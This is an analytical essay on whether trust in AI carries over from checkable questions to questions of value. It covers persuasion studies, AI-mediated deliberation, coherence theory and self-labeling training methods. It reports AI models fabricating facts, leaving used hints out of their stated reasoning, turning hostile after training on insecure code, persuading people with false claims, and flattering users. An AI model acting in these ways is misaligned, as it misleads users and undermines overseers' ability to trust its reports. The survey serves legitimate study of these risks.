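Trust that carries over from checkable questions does less harm if training on checkable tasks also makes an AI better at other tasks. Researchers can measure this only on questions whose answers they know, so they usually test whether training on one kind of question helps on another kind that the model did not practice. The results are mixed, and most come from models that are now old.

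In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT had a model state its confidence and added a Brier score to the usual reward for right answers. The model became better calibrated both on the kinds of question it had practiced and on others, with no loss of accuracy. Training with the ordinary reward alone made calibration worse. Good calibration can therefore carry over to other kinds of question, but developers have to reward it, and poor calibration may carry over too.

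In OpenAI's 2025 tests on questions about public figures, its o3 model answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for the earlier o1, but made up facts in 33% of its answers, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more right ones and more wrong ones. The two models differed in many ways, and the tests do not show how much of the change came from training on checkable problems.

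Candor seems to carry over only partly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with a planted hint and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint when a model had used it. More training on mathematics and coding raised the share of cases in which it did, but that share levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The training rewarded right answers and did little to encourage an honest account of how the model had reached them.

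Training in one field can also do damage in others. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a small set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should rule over humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have learned something broader than a coding habit, perhaps a general willingness to harm the user. The researchers deliberately trained the model on bad examples, so the experiment shows that such effects can occur, not that they are common.

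GPT-4 also did poorly at helping people check its work in Recchia and colleagues' study. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its research suggestions likely to lead someone towards the right answer. Even among suggestions it had marked as high priority, the share was 55%.

### When a listener can judge only the argument

When listeners can't check an answer, they have little to go on besides how convincing the AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted in June 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how convincing AI can be, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and listeners rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The comparison group chatted with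 an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

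The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, each listener could donate from a £1 bonus, and AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

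The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This comparison covers 13 groups and does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

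Listeners were almost unable to tell when the claims were false. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with a listener's feeling that her partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. A listener may therefore take a conversation full of errors as evidence that the AI knows the subject, and trust it more next time.

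Being persuaded can give a person as little new evidence as reading a copied report. Suppose an AI would convince 48% of doubters whether its conclusion was right or wrong. A doubter who is convinced should then return to her original odds. Being convinced could teach her something only if true conclusions were easier to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that, since they used policy positions rather than true and false statements. The conspiracy experiments found such an advantage only when researchers told the AI to use accurate arguments. In the new study, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. All were leading models, so strong general ability did not ensure accuracy when persuading.

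The AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The listeners were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may resist more in ordinary life or trust a friend more than an AI. But each conversation concerned one issue, and many people talk to a chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

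### When carrying trust over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rational belief. This seems too strict. If AI systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning trips, a system's success at grammar is some evidence about its trip planning. Suppose the two skills have a correlation of 0.5 across systems and their scores vary equally. We should then expect a system that is 20 points better than average at grammar to be about 10 points better than average at planning trips. Carrying over 30% of a belief about grammar would be too little in that case, but too much if the skills were unrelated.

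Trust should carry over to the extent that checkable and uncheckable questions require the same ability. A model that translates well between English and Spanish in passages a bilingual person has checked probably also translates well in passages nobody has checked. Its success at Spanish is much weaker evidence that it can judge whether a poem is good. Shulman's plan for testing rules of reasoning on questions with known answers depends on a similar overlap between those questions and the ones we can't check.

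Many questions take several abilities to answer. If a town is deciding whether to close a street to cars, an AI's record at arithmetic is a good reason to trust its traffic totals. Its forecasting record is some evidence for its prediction of shop sales, especially if other towns have closed similar streets. Neither record shows whether a quieter street is worth a longer drive.

The AI also needs to use the ability for the same purpose in both fields. A model that has learned to please its users might recognize that a business plan is weak and still praise it. The user would then not benefit from the model's skill, even though it had carried over from checkable work.

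Where some checking is possible, a small sample from the field itself can replace a guess based on another field. A local historian could pick 20 of an AI's dates at random and look them up in the archive. If 18 are right, the AI's accuracy on such dates is probably between about 70% and 97%. She has to pick them at random because the AI is most likely to know the dates that are easiest to look up.

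## Can agreement or consistency replace a check on questions of value?

A historian can check an AI's dates against an archive, but a town deciding whether a quieter street is worth a longer drive has no comparable record to consult. On questions like that, people often rely on agreement with others or consistency with their other beliefs. Whether either can replace an external check depends on what would make an answer right, and philosophers disagree about that.

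### What a right answer would be

Moral realists hold that some answers are right whatever anyone believes. Constructivists hold that an answer is right if people would accept it after a fair procedure, such as a discussion that includes everyone affected and is free of lies and threats. Relativists hold that an answer is right or wrong only by the standards of a particular society. Expressivists think that "closing the street is unfair" mainly expresses disapproval and does not describe a fact, so the question becomes what to approve of.

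These views differ on what agreement shows and on what it would mean for a belief loop to make moral opinion drift.

| View | What agreement shows | When opinion has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | At most, evidence about the right answer | It has moved for reasons unconnected with the right answer |
| Constructivism | The right answer, if people reached it under the right conditions | It has moved because those conditions failed |
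| Relativism | What the society's standards are | People have become mistaken about their own standards |
| Expressivism | That people share an attitude | It has moved in a way that the speaker disapproves of |

Suppose a town's support for closing streets rises from 40% to 70% over ten years. Nobody has learned anything new about traffic or trade, but the chatbots people use lean slightly towards quiet streets. A realist can say the rise is no evidence for closing streets, but can't say whether opinion has got better or worse, because the chatbots might lean the right way. A constructivist would probably object that residents did not know about the lean. A relativist could say the town may simply have new standards. An expressivist can criticize the change, but only by voicing an attitude of her own, such as disapproval of hidden influence.

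A researcher could test part of this by telling residents about the lean and asking whether they stand by their new opinion. A constructivist would care a lot about the result, and a realist would care less, because people can stand by a mistake. Nobody can test which of the four views is right. Bentham's Bulldog points out that even the claim that moral facts consist of facts about our attitudes is not verifiable.

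### What a majority is worth

For a realist, the best argument for trusting agreement is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that one of them is right, and that each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing it. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

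By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Forecasters have records that show whether they do better than chance, but there is no such record for moral opinion, and many societies accepted slavery for centuries.

Independence matters just as much. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, n voters carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 101 voters and a correlation of 0.2, that is 101 / 21, or about five. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five independent voters is right only 68% of the time. Adding voters hardly helps, because at this correlation even a million would carry no more information than five independent ones.

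People who ask the same AI model before voting can do even worse. Suppose each of the 101 voters has some chance of adopting the model's answer and otherwise decides independently. The model, like the voters, is right 60% of the time.

| Chance that a voter adopts the model's answer | Correlation between two votes | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 98% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 74% |
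| 45% | 0.2 | 60% |

In the last row, only about a third of the voters choose the right answer when the model is wrong, so the majority is nearly always wrong too. The majority is then no more reliable than one person. It does worse than five independent voters, even though the correlation is the same as before, because all the shared error comes from one source.

A better model doesn't fully solve this. If it were right 90% of the time and voters adopted its answer 45% of the time, each voter's accuracy would rise from 60% to about 74%, while the majority's would fall from 98% to 90%. Each voter would have a good reason to consult the model, even though this would make the majority less accurate.

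The 98% figure was never realistic, since neighbors read the same newspapers and went to the same schools before chatbots existed. If people used many different AI models with different errors, AI might make their votes less alike. Where the models share errors, agreement among AI philosophers should be discounted as much as agreement among their users.

Shared errors of this kind are visible where answers are known. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examines systems in which several AI agents discuss a patient's case. One failure it lists is an incorrect consensus suppressing a correct minority view. An auditor has to know which view was correct to count such a failure. If five agents talked a sixth out of a correct moral view, an auditor would see only that the group had agreed.

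### An AI that drafts the agreement

Constructivists care less about how accurate each voter is and more about how people come to agree. Several research groups have tried to use AI to improve that process. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they discussed a question under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. The system used a language model that was already dated then, so the results are best read as history. A round went like this:

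1. Each person in a group of about five privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election among these predicted votes picked the best ones.
4. The people ranked those statements and wrote critiques of the winner, and the system produced revised versions for a final vote.

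Tessler and colleagues also recruited non-professional human mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Group members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. This score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one group in five moving from 3–2 to 4–1. In separate groups, people read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator, and agreement did not change.

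The researchers then ran the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the British population, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

These experiments measured how strongly people endorsed a statement and whether their opinions converged, but could not measure whether the opinions became more correct. A realist might see many groups moving the same way on prisons as some evidence that opinions improved, but every group had the same AI mediator, so the groups were not independent. Tessler and colleagues checked whether a lean in the AI's statements explained the shifts. They found no significant link, but the estimate pointed towards one (p = 0.15), and a test on 200 people could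 easily miss a modest effect.

A constructivist would ask under what conditions people reached agreement. They wrote in private, which protected them from social pressure, and their predicted votes counted equally. But they never spoke to each other, heard no expert testimony and had no one to check their facts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in a later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the original system was deliberately designed to put fair aggregation of opinions ahead of evaluating their substance. If all five people wrongly believed that closing a street always ruins its shops, the group statement could say so and win unanimous support.

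### Choosing the rule for combining opinions

Combining opinions fairly also requires deciding what is fair. Suppose five people rate two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four of them give the first statement 7 and the fifth gives it 1, while all five give the second statement 5. A utilitarian rule, which adds up the ratings, picks the first statement, 29 points to 25. A rule based only on the least satisfied person's rating, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, picks the second. Tessler and colleagues report in their review that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried both kinds of rule. The machine uses ranked voting, which would pick the first statement, since four of the five prefer it. No experiment on endorsement can settle which rule is right, because each rule defines success differently.

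The Habermas Machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. In groups that disagreed at the start, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. But people's own opinions moved more towards the majority than towards the minority.

A system that maximizes endorsement can also get it by saying very little. "The street should work for everyone" would please all sides of the town without telling the council what to do. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but they warn in their review that much larger groups might get short, bland ones. With 1,000 contributors, it would also be hard to check whether a statement rested on opinions the AI had invented. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common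 ground at each table, and combining the results ten tables at a time. People could then inspect the statements at every level.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that optimizes for consensus may work against deliberation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers agreement among positions people already hold from AI that writes the agreement for them. If 70% of a town's residents privately support a trial closure but each believes that most neighbors oppose it, showing them everyone's answers would correct the mistake without arguing for either side. A survey can verify that kind of agreement, so discovering it is much closer to an external check than drafting a statement that people then come to accept.

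### Helping people before they talk

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, kept the AI out of the discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

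The researchers scored each discussion on an index that rewards giving reasons, respecting other people and their arguments, and looking for compromise. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 groups with no opposing views, scores were similar whatever people had done beforehand.

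The same AI model, Gemma 4, questioned the participants and scored the discussions. If seven minutes with the model led people to argue in the style it rates highly, their scores would rise even if the discussions were no better. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a different Google model, had people check 108 messages, and reported good agreement. That makes the problem less likely, but a check on so few messages would probably not reveal a small bias in favor of the chatbot groups.

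The chatbot did not seem to push opinions in any direction. Overall, people's positions moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups, 0.76 in the writing groups and 0.79 in the video groups, and the direction of change did not differ between them. Chatbot users changed their minds earlier, as 30% revised their position before the discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. For a constructivist, better reasons and more respect are themselves improvements in the conditions. A realist would still want to know whether groups that argue well reach the right answer more often, which this study could not test.

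### Consistency with one's other beliefs

A person can also examine her moral views alone. The standard account of how to do this is reflective equilibrium, a term Rawls introduced in 1971. She starts with judgments about particular cases and with principles that seem to explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until her judgments and principles fit together.

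Suppose a resident believes the council should do whatever benefits the most people. Closing the street would please 2,000 pedestrians, but a neighbor who cannot walk far could no longer reach her front door. The resident is sure this would be wrong, so she adds a condition that nobody may lose access to their home. Then she remembers that the council once moved three families to build a flood barrier, which she thinks was justified. She revises the principle again to allow such losses when they prevent a disaster and the council compensates the people affected. In the "wide" version of the method, she also tests her views against the best rival theories and the relevant facts.

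The main objection is that two people can complete this process and still disagree. One resident may start out sure that the council must not restrict movement without consent, and another that it must prevent avoidable illness from traffic fumes. Each can adjust their less important beliefs until all their beliefs are consistent, and the two will still hold opposite views about the street. If realism is true, at least one of them is wrong, and checking for consistency cannot show which. The philosopher Richard Brandt made the related point that fitting moral convictions together does not make any of them more credible if none was credible to begin with.

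Belief loops make this objection more serious. If the resident got her first judgments from a chatbot, the process will refine the chatbot's views. She may also ask a chatbot for a principle that reconciles her beliefs, and a capable one can probably find one for almost any set of beliefs. Training a chatbot to please her could push it toward principles that leave her favorite opinions alone.

### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

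Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence, meaning how well the beliefs in a set support each other, can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true. Erik Olsson reached a similar result in 2005. Their results hold even when independent and equally reliable witnesses each report one claim and the sets of claims start out equally probable.

An example with two sets of three claims shows how it can fail. In each set, the chance that all three claims are true is 5%. The claims in the first set support one another, so learning that one is true raises the chance of another from 15% to 67%. The claims in the second set undermine one another, so learning that one is true lowers the chance of another from 37% to 14%. A separate witness then reports each claim.

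| | Claims that support one another | Claims that undermine one another |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before the reports that all three are true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly two are true | 15% | 0% |
| Exactly one is true | 0% | 95% |
| None is true | 80% | 0% |
| Chance that all three are true after reports from good witnesses | 76% | 84% |
| After reports from poor witnesses | 22% | 17% |
| After reports from worthless witnesses | 5% | 5% |

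Good witnesses are ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. Poor ones are twice as likely, and worthless ones are equally likely either way. With poor witnesses, the mutually supporting set is more probable, as expected. With good witnesses, the other set is more probable. If the mutually supporting set is false, the most likely reason is that one witness made a mistake, while the other set can be false only if two did, which is much less likely when witnesses are good. So we can't tell which set is more probable from coherence alone, because the answer also depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

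The last row is the most important for moral questions. If the reports have no connection with the truth, their coherence leaves the probability unchanged. In reflective equilibrium, a person's moral intuitions are like the witnesses. If the intuitions are somewhat reliable and come from separate sources, their coherence is some evidence that they are true. If the person absorbed three intuitions from the same chatbot, they are closer to one report than to three.

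### Training a model on its own consistency

Some AI researchers now use consistency as a substitute for labels, the marks that tell a model in training which answers are right. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method in which a model labels its own training examples:

1. Give random labels, such as "true" or "false," to a few examples, typically eight.
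2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels.
3. Resolve any contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that both carry the label "true".
4. Keep the new labels if they make the whole set more predictable and less contradictory. Sometimes keep worse ones too, but less and less often, so that the search does not get stuck early.
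5. Repeat, revisiting old labels as well as new ones, then train the model on the result.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spot common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Check solutions to school math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

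These are strong results for a method that uses no answer key. People scored only about 60% on the blog posts. Wen and colleagues say the results seemed too good to be true, so they removed the answers from their data files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

Only the last task is about values, and its "accuracy" means agreement with the majority of four people. So the method learned to match human preferences better than it would have from one person's label for each example, but the test cannot show whether those preferences were good.

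Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, with no human labels for the responses it compared. It scored about the same overall as a version trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. Another Anthropic model assigned the scores.

Their simplest illustration uses four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Marking the second and fourth as true is consistent, but so is marking the first and third as true, which would produce a model that prefers lying and cheating. Consistency rules out only the mixed answers. The method favors the honest labels because a model trained on a great deal of human writing gives them higher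 probability, so the values come from that writing.

This matches a theoretical account in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which finds that such methods succeed when what the model has already learned closely approximates the process that generates the data. A model that had absorbed a common prejudice from its training text could apply that prejudice very consistently when labeling its examples.

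Wen and colleagues tested a limit of the method by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but telling the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. It can bring out an idea already prominent in the model, but it cannot find a preference the model has no reason to expect. If a town cares about something few people have written about, its residents will have to say so.

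Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that related methods can produce labels based on the wrong concept. They did not test Wen and colleagues' method itself, but they tested a stand-in that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. In one experiment, models judged whether public statements, including some by politicians, were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. Political leaning was apparently the more prominent pattern, and labels based on it are perfectly consistent.

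In another experiment they mixed solutions to math problems with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would give confident scores to the math and scores near the middle to the political claims, but all the methods gave about equally confident scores to both. A user who saw only those scores could not have told that half the questions had no answer key. The researchers used older Llama models that answered without written reasoning, so newer systems may do better, and they acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic.

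Canavan and colleagues could find these failures because they had the right answers for the factual tasks. They warn that, in real use, such a method may fail without anyone noticing. Giannone and colleagues' method, which relies on a model's own certainty, has the same gap because they also tested it only where some check existed.

### What agreement and consistency can still catch

Contradictions are the clearest case. If an AI recommends closing a street in a rich district but keeping an identical one open in a poor district, at least one recommendation needs to change unless someone can point to a relevant difference. Anyone can run this test by swapping details and asking again, without knowing whether either street should close. The rule in step 3 of Wen and colleagues' method works the same way. The test shows that something is wrong but not which answer to give up.

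Many value claims also rest on facts that can be checked externally. The 2026 review by Tessler and colleagues describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules were based on patients' time on the waiting list and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this discriminated against older people who had stayed healthy, and whether it gave enough weight to urgent cases. Hospital records can show how many kidneys went to patients over 65, but not how much an extra year of life should count against a long wait. The new rules, which followed 20 years of consultation, weighed ten factors.

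A chatbot could help people separate the factual part from the rest, though the evidence is thin. In Li and colleagues' experiment, writing alone made people less sure that they understood the policy. Earlier research would predict this, since people tend to notice gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something. Talking to the chatbot did not have this effect, although the chatbot asked about the same gaps. Perhaps the conversation helped people work through them. It may also have left people overconfident, because the chatbot had no web access and was instructed to tell them to look up facts themselves.

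Agreement and consistency can both hide the fact that someone was left out. Five drivers can agree about a street and hold consistent views, and their only error may be that nobody asked the people who live on it. Comparing a list of those affected with a list of those who took part is an easy way to catch some of these omissions. Summaries of people's opinions need checking too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and tested 18 AI models on summarizing them. The models tended to under-represent minority positions. Asking another AI to judge the summaries was a poor safeguard, because no general-purpose model's ratings had a correlation above 0.4 with people's. The researchers also asked people directly whether a summary reflected their own opinion, which is slower but much more reliable.

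People who never took part cannot complain that a summary left them out. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that uses real interviews to predict who would support a new proposal and shows the reasoning behind each position. A council could use something similar to look for objections it had not heard, and then ask the people concerned, since the predictions may be wrong. An AI could also suggest groups that the council forgot, such as commuters from the next town. It could even suggest children not yet born and the birds that nest along the street, but whether their interests should count is again a question of value.
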